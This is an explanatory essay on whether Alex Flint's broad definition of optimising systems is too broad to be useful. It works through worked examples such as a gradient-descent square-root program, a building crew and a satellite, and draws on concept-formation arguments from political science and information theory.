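# Is a very general definition of optimising systems too broad to be useful?

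## What an optimising system is

In computer science, optimisation is the search for the input that minimises or maximises a function. Engineers use the word more loosely, for improving a factory or a machine until it serves its purpose. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence use it to mean, roughly, the ability to bring part of the world into a state it would be very unlikely to reach by chance. A chess player and a building crew have this ability, and perhaps natural selection does too. These researchers care about it because they expect it to make powerful AI dangerous. No formal definition has won general acceptance, and according to *Defining optimization*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, people mostly feel that they know optimisation when they see it.

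Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* gives one of the widest definitions of an optimising system. It defines one as a system that tends towards a small set of states from any starting point in a larger set, even if something disturbs it on the way. A room with a thermostat, a growing tree and a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley all qualify. People disagree about whether a definition this broad is useful, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how the parts of the definition fit together.

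The ball's *configuration space* is the set of all the states it could be in under a chosen description, which in this case covers every position and velocity it might have. A finer description would list the position of every atom in the ball and the hillside. The *target set* contains the states towards which the system tends. For the ball, these are the states in which it rests at the lowest point, or at any one of several low points if the valley floor is uneven. The *basin of attraction* contains the starting states from which the system tends towards the target set, which for the ball means roughly everywhere inside the surrounding ridge. Flint requires the basin to be larger than the target set, so a capped bottle of water does not qualify, because the water only stays where it already was. Every basin also has an edge, which for the ball is the ridge. A ball that starts on the far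 side rolls somewhere else, and Flint says that a system "dies" when it is pushed past its edge.

A *perturbation* is a change that somebody or something makes to the system's state from outside, while the system is running. Someone picks up the rolling ball and puts it down higher on the slope, or gives it a flick sideways, and it still ends at the bottom. It need not survive every kind of interference. Carve the ball into a cube and it will stop rolling, but the system still counts, because there are some kinds of disturbance that it absorbs. (How many kinds, and how large, is what Flint calls robustness; he adds two further scales, duality and retargetability.)

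Flint rules out moving billiard balls and orbiting satellites as optimising systems because both fail this test. Nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest. A small push changes a satellite's orbit only slightly, but the satellite has no tendency to return to its old orbit.

The clause about perturbations is strictly redundant if the configuration space is complete, because a system pushed to another state within its basin will, by definition, still head for the target. The clause matters when the description is partial. If the configuration space covers only positions and velocities, for example, it doesn't include the ball becoming a cube, and whether the system can cope with that change is a separate question. The clause also focuses Flint's definition on whether a system gets back on track, whereas an earlier measure by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is based on how improbable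 the final state was.

### A program that finds the square root of two

The first worked example in *The ground of optimization* is a few lines of Python that compute √2. The program uses gradient descent to find the x that minimises (x² − 2)². It starts from a guess of 1, calculates the slope of the function there, and moves x slightly downhill by subtracting the slope times a step size of 0.001. It repeats this from each new x until the slope is smaller than 0.00000001.

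The slope at x is 4x(x² − 2). At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next value is 1.004. The steps are small, and the program needs well over a thousand of them. Suppose someone uses a debugger to overwrite x with 3 halfway through. The slope at 3 is 84, so the next value is 2.916, and x starts falling back towards √2. The program recovers without any check for tampering because each step starts from the current value of x. Most software doesn't recover like this. If someone overwrites a variable in a web server in the middle of a request, the server will probably crash or send the wrong answer.

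The target is the state in which x holds √2, and the perturbation is overwriting x. Flint gives the basin as the states in which x holds "each representable floating point number", meaning any number the machine can store. This basin is too large, and we can calculate by how much.

Each step replaces x with x(1.008 − 0.004x²). When |x| is below about 15.9 (x² < 252), the bracket is positive, so x keeps its sign. Positive starting values in this range settle at √2 and negative ones at −√2, where the function is just as small. Zero stays at zero because the slope there is zero. When |x| is above about 22.4 (x² > 502), the bracket is below −1, so every step flips the sign of x and increases its size. When |x| is between these two values, x changes sign but shrinks, and it ends at one root or the other depending on how many times it has flipped.

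| Start | Slope | Next value | Where x ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 1.004 | √2 |
| 3 | 84 | 2.916 | √2 |
| 15 | 13,380 | 1.62 | √2 |
| 20 | 31,840 | −11.84 | −√2 |
| 25 | 62,300 | −37.3 | grows without limit |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | −1.004 | −√2 |

The next few values after 25 are roughly −37, 170 and −19,500, and the number soon becomes too large for the machine to hold.

The stopping rule also excludes starting guesses near zero from the basin. Within about a billionth of zero, the slope is already below the threshold, so the program halts at once and returns the starting guess as its answer. The numbers Python can store are densest near zero and become sparser as they get larger. Nearly half of them lie within that tiny range around zero and about half lie beyond 22.4, so fewer than one in a hundred leads to √2.

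The example still fits the definition, which only requires a basin larger than the target. A hundredth of the storable numbers is still an enormous number of starting points for a single target. The calculation also shows two things that are easy to miss when the system is a ball or a tree. First, the edge of the basin depends on the step size as well as on the function. With a step of 0.0001, x diverges if it starts at about 70.7 or above. Second, the basin depends on which target one names. If either root counts as success, 20 and −1 are also inside the basin.

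One program might find √2 by repeated correction, and another by algebra, setting the slope to zero and solving for x in one step. Both programs print the same number, but if someone overwrites the second program's answer, nothing will correct it. In ordinary usage both solve an optimisation problem, but only the first fits Flint's definition comfortably.

### A team that builds a house

Flint's physical counterpart is a building crew in a sealed chamber stocked with food, beds, lighting, a power source, building materials and a blueprint. The crew has suitable instructions and incentives. Left to itself, this collection of matter tends towards a state that includes a house matching the blueprint. The basin is all the arrangements in which the workers are alive and able and the materials are usable. The target set is the far smaller set of arrangements in which those materials form the house.

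If someone pulled down a wall at night and scattered the timber, the crew would find the mess in the morning, fetch the timber and put the wall back up. They would be doing for the house what the next gradient step does for x. The mechanisms are very different, since the crew has to notice the damage and work out a repair, but the definition applies to both because it concerns where the system goes, whatever mechanism gets it there.

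The system can leave this basin more easily than it may appear. Flint points out that killing the workers or burning the materials would end the tendency towards a finished house. A visitor who carried a few bricks out of the chamber every night would eventually do the same, once the spare bricks ran out. If someone swapped the blueprint, the crew would work just as persistently, but towards a different house.

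Time also complicates the definition. If the chamber stays sealed for long enough, the crew eats all the food, the power source runs down and everything inside decays, including the house. Read strictly, the definition would therefore cover no physical system. Flint does not consider this serious, since physicists often talk about steady states without adding that the universe will eventually run down. He suggests either assuming an outside power supply or saying that a system optimises up to some time T. Either seems good enough, though under the second the same chamber can count as an optimising system over a year but not over a century.

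### Why there is no "optimiser" in the definition

Flint's definition applies to the crew, the bricks and the chamber taken together, and it does not depend on identifying one part as the optimiser. He deliberately leaves out the natural distinction between a crew that optimises and bricks that are optimised.

One reason is that looking for such a part can lead to silly questions. Daniel Filan had challenged earlier definitions by asking whether a person's liver is an optimiser of that person's income, since a person could earn little without one. Flint answers that the person and the surrounding economy together are an optimising system, that the liver is necessary to it, and that there is no further fact about whether the liver is the part "doing" the optimising. He compares this to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. Another reason is that some systems cannot be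 divided into an optimiser and something it optimises. His main example is a tree.

A third reason is that looking only at the thing that changes leaves out what changes it. In the square-root program, a processor changes x by following code that somebody could also alter. Flint insists that the real configurations are those of the atoms in the computer, rather than the positions of x on the number line. The arithmetic above supports him to some extent, because the step size and stopping rule help determine which starting points lead to √2, and neither is part of the function (x² − 2)².

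His insistence on complete systems also draws partly on Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski's work on embedded agency. They argue that theories that separate the agent from its environment have problems, because real agents are made of the same stuff as their surroundings, and their surroundings can alter them.

A definition that covers only whole systems doesn't help someone who wants to know which component to inspect or switch off. Dovetail's *Optimization* uses two terms, for this or a similar reason. An "optimizing system" is the whole, and an "optimizer" is a particular region of it to which one may be able to attribute the effect, provided that the system's states have regions. Flint would probably not object, as long as nobody assumes that every optimising system contains an optimiser. He grants that the concept is still useful to people who design intelligent systems, and his second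 scale, duality, measures how cleanly such a part can be picked out.

### Attractors

This idea has long existed in mathematics, where a dynamical system is a set of states together with a rule that takes each state to the next one. An *attractor* is a set of states that nearby states evolve towards, and that the system stays near if something disturbs it slightly. Flint himself describes an optimising system as a dynamical system with one or more attractors, and he calls the attractor the "target set".

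The square-root program's rule has three fixed points, or values that it leaves unchanged: √2, −√2 and 0. Only √2 and −√2 are attractors, because an attractor must also draw in nearby values. Close to √2, each step removes about 1.6 per cent of the remaining error. Close to zero, each step increases x's distance from zero by about 0.8 per cent.

An attractor can be a limit cycle, which is a loop that the system goes round forever. Flint at one point wrongly gives a satellite in orbit as an example. A limit cycle that is an attractor pulls nearby paths towards itself, but an idealised satellite has other possible orbits on either side of its own and will stay in any of them. His essay had already correctly ruled out the satellite as an optimising system because it does not return to its orbit after a push.

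He also wonders whether the theory covers systems that converge in some respects and drift in others, as when the house gets finished but the workers' boots may be anywhere. It does, because the attractor can be a larger set that includes every position of the boots. The system converges on that set but not on any single point in it.

So the definition contains little new mathematics. Flint proposes that people use it when they talk about optimisation in the physical world, whether by machines, organisms or groups of people.

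### One definition for a ball and a firm

That proposal also counts everything else that has an attractor as an optimising system, and some readers reject it for that reason. *Robust Constraint*, an unfinished set of notes towards a rival definition, calls Flint's definition "way too lenient" and rejects any notion of optimisation that admits a ball rolling downhill, unless someone can produce a good theoretical reason for it or evidence that it is useful. The demand is reasonable, because a clear definition can still group together things that have nothing interesting in common.

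Others accept the ball as an optimising system, but with slight reluctance. In *Defining optimization*, under the heading "attractors as boring optimization", Dovetail concedes that people care about optimisation because it is unusual or impressive, and that very simple systems with attractors are neither. The group counts them anyway, and says that the more interesting cases are the ones we call agents.

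*Draft*, an unfinished introduction to the subject, compares the two kinds of case on an imaginary planet. Probes land all over the surface and roll to the bottom of its craters. A rocket takes off from the same planet and carries samples back to Earth. *Draft* counts both as optimising systems, one very simple and one very complex. The probes would reach the bottom with almost anything inside them, but the rocket can't leave the ground unless its sensors, computers and controls are set up exactly right.

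The definition does not distinguish between systems that deal with obstacles in very different ways. A thermostat brings a room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, a tree grows a new branch, a firm that loses a supplier finds another, and a ball pushed uphill rolls back down. All four tend towards a small target set and recover from some disturbances. But most of what anyone would want to know about a firm is how it deals with unforeseen obstacles, or what it would do under new instructions, and in these respects the ball and the firm are nothing alike. So it is fair to ask what a reader learns from being told that something is an optimising system, if it could still be like the ball or like the firm.

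## Ways in which a definition can be too broad

People who think a definition is too broad often do little more than say so. A commenter on *ontology for ai cults and cyber egregores* proposed the term "outcome influencing system" for a class that includes plants, viruses, thermostats and people. A reader liked the idea but wondered whether such a general definition would "start losing meaning", or at least need subdividing. The commenter had worried about this too, but had decided that a definition that was too broad was better than one that was too narrow.

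The same worry about Flint's broad definition is easier to assess as an explicit argument:

1. A term has meaning only if it excludes something.
2. The more things a term covers, the less we learn about each of them from hearing that it applies.
3. The broad definition covers nearly everything.
4. So we learn almost nothing from hearing that something is an optimising system, and we must divide the class.

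### Does a term have to exclude something?

Taken literally, the first premise is false. The phrase "can be broken down into prime factors" applies to every whole number above 1. People understood it before anyone had proved that it applies to all of them, and they learned something from the proof. They understood it because they knew what it would take for a number not to fit the description.

That suggests a weaker and more plausible requirement, that whoever introduces a term should be able to say what would not count. The political scientist Sartori defends something close to this in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970). He thought his colleagues, who wanted terms that would work in every country, had widened some of them until they would fit anything. Researchers can't learn anything by checking whether such a term applies, because it would apply whatever they observed.

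Sartori's example is the word "group" in the group theory of politics. The theorists never explained what a group is not, so nobody could come across a non-group. The theory still inspired plenty of field research in the 1950s. Sartori says this was because the researchers had narrower, more concrete groups in mind, so their findings had little connection with the theory. The term "optimising system" carries a similar risk, because someone who pictures a robot may draw conclusions that don't follow for a tree.

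He thinks that terms without an opposite can still be useful as chapter headings or as the main entries in a filing system. The broad definition seems more useful than that, because Flint gives conditions that a system can fail and names systems that he thinks fail them.

### Generality and content

The economist Boulding (1956) defends the second premise in *General Systems Theory*, where he wrote that "all we can say about practically everything is almost nothing". He thought that theories always lose content as they gain generality. His extreme example is mathematics, which covers every thinkable relationship and so has no necessary connection with the actual world.

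Boulding thought that for each purpose, at each level of abstraction, there is an optimum degree of generality somewhere between complete specificity and complete generality. He thought that a completely specific theory would have no meaning, and he suspected that the individual sciences were often less general than the optimum.

Information theory can quantify the loss. It measures how much we learn from a message by how improbable the message was beforehand. If a fraction *p* of a population satisfies a condition, learning that a randomly chosen member satisfies it conveys log₂(1/*p*) bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question conveys one bit when both answers were equally likely.

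| Share that qualifies | Bits from "it qualifies" | Bits from "it doesn't" | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.014 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.014 | 0.08 |

The premise is right about the cases that qualify. When 99 per cent of a population are optimising systems, learning that one of them is an optimising system provides about a seventieth of a bit of information. But the average column is symmetrical, so a test that almost everything fails is, on average, as uninformative as one that almost everything passes. Someone who narrows a definition can easily make it too narrow.

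Bits also don't measure usefulness. Perhaps half of all objects contain an odd number of atoms, so learning that the number in a particular chair is odd would convey a full bit but be useless.

The figures also apply only to a listener who already knows how common optimising systems are and what follows from being one. If 99 per cent of a population qualify, anything that follows from qualifying is true of at least 99 per cent of the population. A listener who knows all this learns almost nothing from being told that a particular member qualifies. Most listeners don't know it, though, and working out what follows from a general condition is a large part of what theorists do.

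One of Boulding's examples shows how a broad definition can be useful. He defines a "population" as any collection of similar individuals that enter it, age and leave it, which includes collections of animals, capital goods and molecules. An economist learns very little about a country's machines from hearing that they form a population, but can then use equations that ecologists worked out for births and deaths.

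Boulding discusses something close to the broad definition. He observes that every discipline studies some kind of "individual", from the electron to the state. One way to explain an individual's behaviour is to treat certain conditions as preferred and describe how it restores them after a disturbance. Boulding sees this as a promising subject for general theory because it turns up everywhere.

### How much does the broad definition cover?

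Anyone who claims that the definition covers nearly everything has to say which set of things they mean. Besides billiard balls and satellites, *The ground of optimization* excludes a rock on a beach, which, like the water in the capped bottle, only stays as it already was. According to Flint, a neural network that identifies faces by passing each image once through its layers is an AI system but not an optimising system. He also excludes the universe as a whole. It drifts towards disorder, but disordered states make up almost all of its possible states, so the target set is hardly smaller than the basin of attraction.

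Nobody has counted what fraction of systems qualify, and it isn't obvious how anyone would count systems, but the fraction clearly varies between kinds of system. All healthy young trees are optimising systems, so a gardener learns nothing from hearing that one of them is. A programmer learns a good deal from hearing that an unfamiliar program is an optimising system, because that means it recovers when someone overwrites its main variable, and few programs do. If only one in a hundred does, the programmer gains 6.64 bits of information.

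Critics generally consider a different group, the things that somebody might already suspect of pursuing a goal, such as thermostats, animals, firms and AI agents. Most of these meet the definition, so the critics' argument is a serious one for this group.

Even if a label conveys little, it doesn't follow that we should divide the class. We could also drop the label, or keep it as a heading and put the content elsewhere. The choice depends on what is wrong with the definition.

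### Four complaints

Gerring (1999), in *What Makes a Concept Good?*, argues that no single rule determines whether a concept is good, and proposes eight criteria. They include differentiation (how clearly the concept separates its members from other things), depth (how many further properties the members share) and theoretical utility. A concept can meet one criterion well and another badly. Someone who calls a definition "too broad" could likewise be making any of at least four criticisms, each of which needs its own evidence.

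The definition could be **vacuous**, meaning that every system satisfies it. Some people do argue that everything optimises something. To show that the definition is vacuous, a critic would need a way to give any system a configuration space, a basin and a target set that meet Flint's conditions. Flint's satellite example doesn't fully refute the objection, because it only shows that a satellite fails the conditions under the description he chose. A full refutation would need a system that fails them under every description the definition permits.

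**A definition can be too broad because the things it covers share too little to support inferences.** The category of mammals does support them. If we learn that an unfamiliar animal feeds its young on milk, we can guess that it also has hair, warm blood and three small bones in its middle ear, though none of these is part of what "feeds its young on milk" means. To show that a definition of optimising systems is too broad in this way, a critic would have to look for properties that go together like this among the systems it covers, and fail to find them.

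A definition is not necessarily too broad just because the cases it covers have no single property in common. Collier and Mahon (1993), in *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited*, imagine six cases and six attributes, where each case lacks a different attribute. A researcher who starts with one case and drops each attribute that a later case lacks will end up with none. Yet any two of the cases share four attributes, and the researcher would have discarded a useful category.

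Some inferences hold for every optimising system. We can predict roughly where it will end up without knowing exactly where it started, and to stop it for good, we must push it out of its basin, keep pushing it or change how it works. These inferences are useful, but they do little more than restate the definition. Nobody seems to have found anything else that a ball and a firm have in common because both are optimising systems. The complaint looks fairly strong for the class as a whole, although it may not hold for parts of it.

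**Membership depends on the describer.** Evidence for this would be two people who agree on all the physical facts, describe the system in equally reasonable ways, and disagree about whether it qualifies. For example, Flint excludes a billiard table because moving one ball changes where the balls come to rest. But friction always brings the balls to rest. Suppose the target set contains every arrangement in which all the balls are still. This set is a tiny part of a configuration space that covers every combination of positions and velocities, and the balls end up in it whether or not someone moves one of them.

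Flint enlarges the target set in the same way for his tree. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape, but the tree still counts as an optimising system because its target set includes every fully grown shape. His definition has no rule that allows a larger target set for the tree but forbids it for the billiard balls.

The commenter who proposed outcome influencing systems found a related problem, which is that one could draw a boundary around an arbitrary piece of the world and say that it prefers whatever it happens to do. The commenter called this "clearly nonsense" but wanted a more precise account of why.

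A definition can still be useful if it depends on how we describe the system. An object's speed also depends on a choice, which is what we measure it against, but physicists state that choice and know how to convert between choices. People who use the broad definition can state their choices too, by naming the configuration space and the target set each time, but they don't yet have comparable rules for converting between them.

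**A definition can be too broad for its purpose.** A critic who says so has to identify the purpose and show that the definition doesn't serve it. Flint has more than one purpose. He begins by asking how a program that solves an optimisation problem is related to a crew that builds a house. Breadth helps here, because a definition has to cover both to answer the question. Later he says that optimising systems deserve special attention because of "their potential to reshape the world". A ball in a valley fits the definition but has no such potential, so the definition is far too broad for this purpose.

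A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* argues that if we spoke only of the risks from optimisation, we would have to include pandemics, because bacteria optimise for infection, and runaway global warming, because it optimises for a higher temperature. These dangers need very different solutions from the danger of powerful AI. The reviewer thinks the definition leaves out an essential property, the ability to learn what kind of world one is in and steer it accordingly.

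That is a good objection to using the broad definition as a list of dangerous things, but a weaker one to using it as a first step. In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail wants a formal definition that settles whether a given system is an optimising system, and accepts that people may need separate methods to find out in practice. A definition could do this well without separating dangerous systems from harmless ones.

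### Adding a condition and dropping one

Sartori offers a way to keep a term general without giving up its content, using an old distinction in logic between *extension* and *intension*. A term's extension is the class of things it applies to, and its intension is the set of properties a thing must have for the term to apply. The extension of "triangle" is all triangles, and its intension is being a closed figure with three straight sides.

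He arranges terms on a "ladder of abstraction". In his example, "civil service" is on a low rung, because it applies only where there is a modern state. "Administration" is higher and "staff" is higher still, since even a society without a formal government can have a staff of some kind. Each step up removes properties and takes in more cases. Each step down adds properties and usually loses cases. (If every case already has the added property, the step down loses none, and we learn nothing new about which cases are which.)

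Sartori thinks a term should be widened by openly removing some properties and keeping the rest precise. He objects to conceptual stretching, which is applying a term to new cases while blurring its meaning. Flint mostly avoids this. He explicitly drops the requirements that an optimising system have a mind, an intention or a separate part that does the optimising. The remaining definition is fairly precise, except that the target set can be chosen freely.

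We could make the broad term more specific by defining a sub-class, such as the optimising systems that work by negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal drives a correction that shrinks the gap. A thermostat would belong to this sub-class, but a ball would not. Suppose that 99 per cent of some population are optimising systems and 10 per cent are optimising systems that work by negative feedback. Learning that something belongs to the sub-class then gives us 3.32 bits of information. Only 0.014 bits come from learning that it is an optimising system, and the rest come from learning that it works by negative feedback.

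Sartori would still keep the broad term because it makes the sub-classes comparable. He argues that we can ask which of two things has more of a property only after we have put them in the same class. Without the broad term, we would have no stated respect in which to compare thermostats, trees and firms.

Some phrases look like names of sub-classes but are not. In *Democracy with Adjectives*, Collier and Levitsky (1997) studied the hundreds of terms that political scientists had coined for new regimes, and found that the adjectives served two different purposes. They start from a minimal definition of democracy, which requires contested elections without massive fraud, votes for all adults, and civil liberties. Britain and the United States meet this definition, but Guatemala probably did not, at least until the mid-1990s.

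"Parliamentary democracy" adds a condition to this definition. It covers Britain but not the United States, and everything it covers is a democracy. "Illiberal democracy" drops a condition, since it refers to countries that hold elections but lack full civil liberties. It covers Guatemala but not Britain or the United States. Collier and Levitsky call terms like this "diminished" sub-types. These terms are still informative because they identify what is missing as well as what is present, but a diminished sub-type of democracy is not a kind of democracy, since it fails one of the definition's conditions.

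Collier and Levitsky (2009) later restate this distinction in *Conceptual Hierarchies in Comparative Research*, comparing an ordinary sub-type to a kind of thing and a diminished sub-type to a whole with a part missing. They add that a diminished sub-type makes sense only if we know what it is diminished from.

In discussions of optimisation, some phrases add a condition to the broad definition and others drop one. "Optimising system with negative feedback" adds a condition. "Optimising system that can't recover from disturbances" drops one, so anything that fits it falls outside the definition, as the program that finds √2 by algebra would. Flint switches between the two uses when he discusses the universe. He says that it doesn't qualify, then adds in brackets that it might be more accurate to call it an extremely weak optimising system. The universe belongs to the class if "weak" means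 that it meets the conditions to a very small degree, but not if "weak" means that it fails one of them.

People can also disagree about which class to diminish. Political scientists had described the Colombia of 1958 to 1974 as a "restricted", "controlled" or "limited" democracy, among other things. Bruce Bagley rejected these labels and called it an inclusionary authoritarian regime. Similarly, one could describe the algebraic program as an optimising system with something missing, or simply as a calculator.

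### What to do about a broad definition

Anyone who finds the definition too broad has at least five options, and most of them can be combined.

The simplest response is to accept the breadth and use the term as a heading, or as the subject of whatever general theory people can build. Boulding gives this some support when he says that knowing some economics helps anyone trying to manage an economy, even though the economics of his day relied on models suited to much simpler systems. But he also warns against treating such a theory as the final word.

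Another option is to narrow the definition by adding a condition that the ball does not meet. Collier and Levitsky describe political scientists doing this to democracy. Some required that an elected government have effective power to govern, which excluded Chile, El Salvador and Paraguay, where the armed forces kept control of certain matters. Many of their colleagues accepted the change. The danger is what Collier and Levitsky call "definitional gerrymandering", in which someone rewrites the definition whenever a case is inconvenient. A condition designed only to exclude balls would invite this criticism. A condition would be more convincing if it also explained why balls differ from thermostats and sorted new cases sensibly.

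A third possibility is to rank optimising systems by degree, so that the ball counts but scores very low. This avoids a sharp cut-off, which can hide differences between systems. Collier and Adcock report that when researchers test explanations of how democratic countries are, their results depend on where they draw the line between democracies and other countries. But calling optimisation a matter of degree doesn't provide a way to measure it, and Sartori would insist on first settling which property is being ranked.

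One can also keep the broad definition and divide it into sub-classes. Dovetail does this with agents, which it treats as a special type of optimising process that is especially dangerous because, unlike a ball, agents are "trying" to bring about the changes they make. The main drawback is that sub-classes can produce too many overlapping terms. Collier and Levitsky complain that many of the new terms for regimes meant roughly the same thing. The commenter on outcome influencing systems argues that sub-classes can also rest on the wrong differences. We can describe a thermostat's preferences exactly and a person's only roughly, but this may be due to our methods, and it would be a poor reason to put the two in different classes. The commenter would rather describe the members' characteristics first and base the divisions on them.

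The last option is to describe each system along several dimensions, as Flint does with robustness, duality and retargetability. If each dimension had two values, three dimensions would give eight possible profiles. A profile would convey three bits of information if the dimensions were independent and both values of each were equally common. If the dimensions always rose and fell together, a profile would convey only one bit, and a single scale would be just as informative.

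None of these five options by itself removes the dependence on the describer. Sub-classes of optimising systems and scores both still depend on the choice of target set. For example, someone who takes the billiard balls' target to be "all at rest" will also have to say how robustly they reach it, while someone who takes the target to be their exact final positions will find nothing to score.

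## Whether every system can be described as optimising something

Any system can be described as perfectly maximising a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that someone prefers. We can construct one by assigning 1 to the complete history of what the system actually does and 0 to every other history. The system then gets the highest possible score. This works for a chess champion, a rock, or a coin tossed a hundred times. If a similar construction made every system fit the broad definition of an optimising system, the definition would be vacuous.

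In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail doubts that the trick is a serious problem, but thinks a good definition has to make clear why. A hundred tosses of the coin can come out in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, so a function that singles out one sequence takes 100 bits to specify. A plain list of the tosses takes the same number, so the function doesn't summarise them. It is also useless for prediction, because after 50 tosses, 2⁵⁰ such functions fit the results so far, and half of them favour heads on the next toss. We can tell which function fits the whole sequence only after the last toss.

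Flint's definition also depends on more than one run. If someone had jogged the table at toss 40, the coin would probably have produced a different sequence, and the function would have scored it 0. One could change the function to assign 1 to every history that the system's laws allow, whatever state it starts in. The system would then score 1 from any starting state, but only because we have decided to call obeying the laws of physics a preference. Flint's target set contains states, not histories, and many different starting states have to lead into a few, which may not happen even when a system obeys its laws.

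An idealised clock hand is one example. It has twelve positions and moves to the next one every hour, so it visits all twelve again and again. Any set of positions that it enters and never leaves must therefore contain all twelve. That makes the target set as large as the whole configuration space, and no basin can be larger. Grouping the positions doesn't help, because the hand also keeps visiting every group. If someone pushes the hand two hours ahead, it stays two hours ahead for good. The hand fails Flint's conditions whichever target set we choose, so the broad definition is not vacuous. (A real pendulum clock does qualify, because the pendulum returns to its usual swing after a nudge.)

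Dovetail makes a related point about *ergodic* systems, whose trajectories eventually spread out over the whole state space. In some sense, nothing can optimise in such a system. But the laws of physical systems are often ergodic, and we regularly see what looks like optimisation in them, so Dovetail suggests that optimisation can be temporary.

### A goal without a destination

A utility function over states is a more serious problem than one over histories, because it looks like a reasonable replacement for the target set. A reader of *The ground of optimization* suggested to Flint that a system should count as optimising if it robustly increases some utility function. The reader's example was someone who wants to travel as fast as possible. Whatever speed the traveller has reached, they try to go faster, so there is no set of states to call the target. Flint's essay already contained a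 similar case, a person trying to make money, whose target is a high bank balance with no upper limit.

Ranking states would also account for near misses. Suppose a system fills the world with dogs but reliably ends up one short of the maximum. If the target set contains only the state with the most dogs possible, the system always misses it, although most people would call the system a dog-maximiser.

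Flint agreed that a target set can't describe a system that moves in a direction with no destination. But he worried that if we use a ranking of states instead, every system becomes an optimising system, because we can always find some ranking that fits what it does. We could require the ranking to have a short description, or one shorter than rival explanations, but he found this "quite dicey". He wanted the definition to pick out systems that "get back on track" after a push.

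The reader wasn't sure that every system could be described as optimising something, and offered a test case. A rock sits in a box in an otherwise empty universe, and nothing happens. Someone moves the rock out of the box, and nothing else happens. It is hard to say what this system is optimising. A constant utility function, which gives every state the same number, would fit, but the reader ruled it out for the same reason one would rule out a target set containing every state. Flint conceded the point. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a similar case, a stone that craves cheese. Because the stone can't move, pursuing cheese as well as it can is the same as behaving randomly.

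Whether every system counts as optimising under some ranking depends on whether the definition requires utility to rise or only not to fall. The rock never moves by itself, so it meets the weaker requirement under any ranking. For example, if we rank positions higher the further right they are, the rock never drifts left to a lower-ranked one. It fails the stronger requirement under every ranking, because its utility never rises either.

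Under the stricter rule, the two versions of the definition are much closer than the exchange suggests. Take a system with finitely many states, where each state determines the next. Suppose a ranking never falls as the system runs, and rises when the system goes from state A to state B. The system can never return to A, because the ranking would have to fall on the way. So A lies outside the set of states where the system ends up, and that set has a basin larger than itself. Conversely, given a target set that the system never leaves and a larger basin, we can rank the states in the basin by how few steps remain before the system enters the target. Both versions therefore admit the same systems, apart from the question of how small the target must be. Another reader had suggested something similar, that the two might be "dual to each other".

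This argument fails for the traveller only if the traveller can always reach a higher speed. A real traveller has limited fuel, and the highest speed it allows can serve as the target. Even with unlimited fuel, relativity keeps the traveller below the speed of light, so we could choose the top one per cent of speeds as the target set. This set is small when measured by speed, but we could equally well describe the traveller by kinetic energy, which has no upper limit. The same set then covers an infinite range of energies, while all the speeds below it cover only a finite range.

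### How small and how simple

When Flint conceded the example of the rock, he proposed measuring the degree of optimisation by the size of the target set relative to the basin. In bits, this is log₂(basin ÷ target). The rock scores zero because its target set and basin are the same size. A system whose target set is half the size of its basin scores one bit. If the basin has 1,000 states and the target set has 999, the score is 0.0014 bits. It is unclear whether that is enough, because the definition has no threshold for "small".

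Requiring the target set to be small, even without a threshold for how small, helps answer the objection that we can call whatever states a system ends up in its target. If we describe billiard balls only by their positions and allow for all the ways someone might disturb them, they could stop almost anywhere. A target set containing all these outcomes would cover practically the whole configuration space.

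The other proposed limit, a simple description of the target, works less well by itself. It rules out the coin, whose target takes as long to describe as its history. But the constant utility function is the simplest, so we would still have to exclude it separately. "All the balls are at rest" is also simple, while the house Flint's building crew is working on might take thousands of pages to specify. We could shorten this to "a house that matches the blueprint on the table", which seems fair, but much of the description would then be inside the system, and we would have to decide whether to count it.

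The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in, but for computer programs this dependence is limited. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that produce an object differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the object is. One of Flint's readers wanted a similar guarantee for people who describe optimising systems differently, but suspected that it might be impossible. Even if such a guarantee exists, the fixed number could easily be larger than the length of a thermostat's whole description, which would make the guarantee useless for comparing thermostats with rocks.

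Another reader thought that whether a system counts as optimising depends mostly on whether the target set feels like a natural class to the observer. This depends on what the observer has seen before. People also build things to fit their own categories, and those things then make the categories look natural to everyone else. For example, a room at exactly 20 degrees probably seems a more natural target to people who grew up with thermostats.

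### Registers and boundaries

A score in bits is easy to inflate. Adding a 64-bit register that the system resets to zero at every step raises any system's score by 64 bits, because the register can start with any of 2⁶⁴ values, which makes the basin 2⁶⁴ times as large while the target set stays the same size. A program that only sets a 64-bit variable to zero therefore scores 64 bits, more than the square-root program, which scores less than 58 bits because it brings fewer than one in a hundred of the 2⁶⁴ storable numbers to √2.

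If the register exists only in the description, we can exclude it by requiring that every dimension of the configuration space correspond to something a person could actually change. A real register is harder to exclude, because the machine does bring 2⁶⁴ possible states to one and will do it again if someone interferes, even though the task is easy. The reader who raised this problem suggested also counting how many other optimising systems would have the same target set, since many simple devices can zero a register but few can find a square root. Nobody seems to have worked this out in detail.

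Whether a system counts as optimising can also depend on where its boundary is drawn. Someone at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted under Flint's essay, showed this using Flint's example of a satellite. Flint excludes the satellite because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push. But thin air gradually slows a satellite in low orbit until it crashes, and many satellites carry thrusters to keep them where their operators want them.

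| What the system includes | Target set | Does it qualify? | What counts as a perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and gravity | Its present orbit | No | Any push |
| Satellite, gravity and air drag | Wreckage on the ground | Yes | Thrusters firing |
| Satellite, gravity and thrusters | The chosen orbit | Yes | Air drag |

Drag and thrusters swap roles between the last two rows, but the rows don't contradict each other. An engineer could accept all three rows, and would learn from them that the satellite will come down without its thrusters and stay up with them, at least until the fuel runs out.

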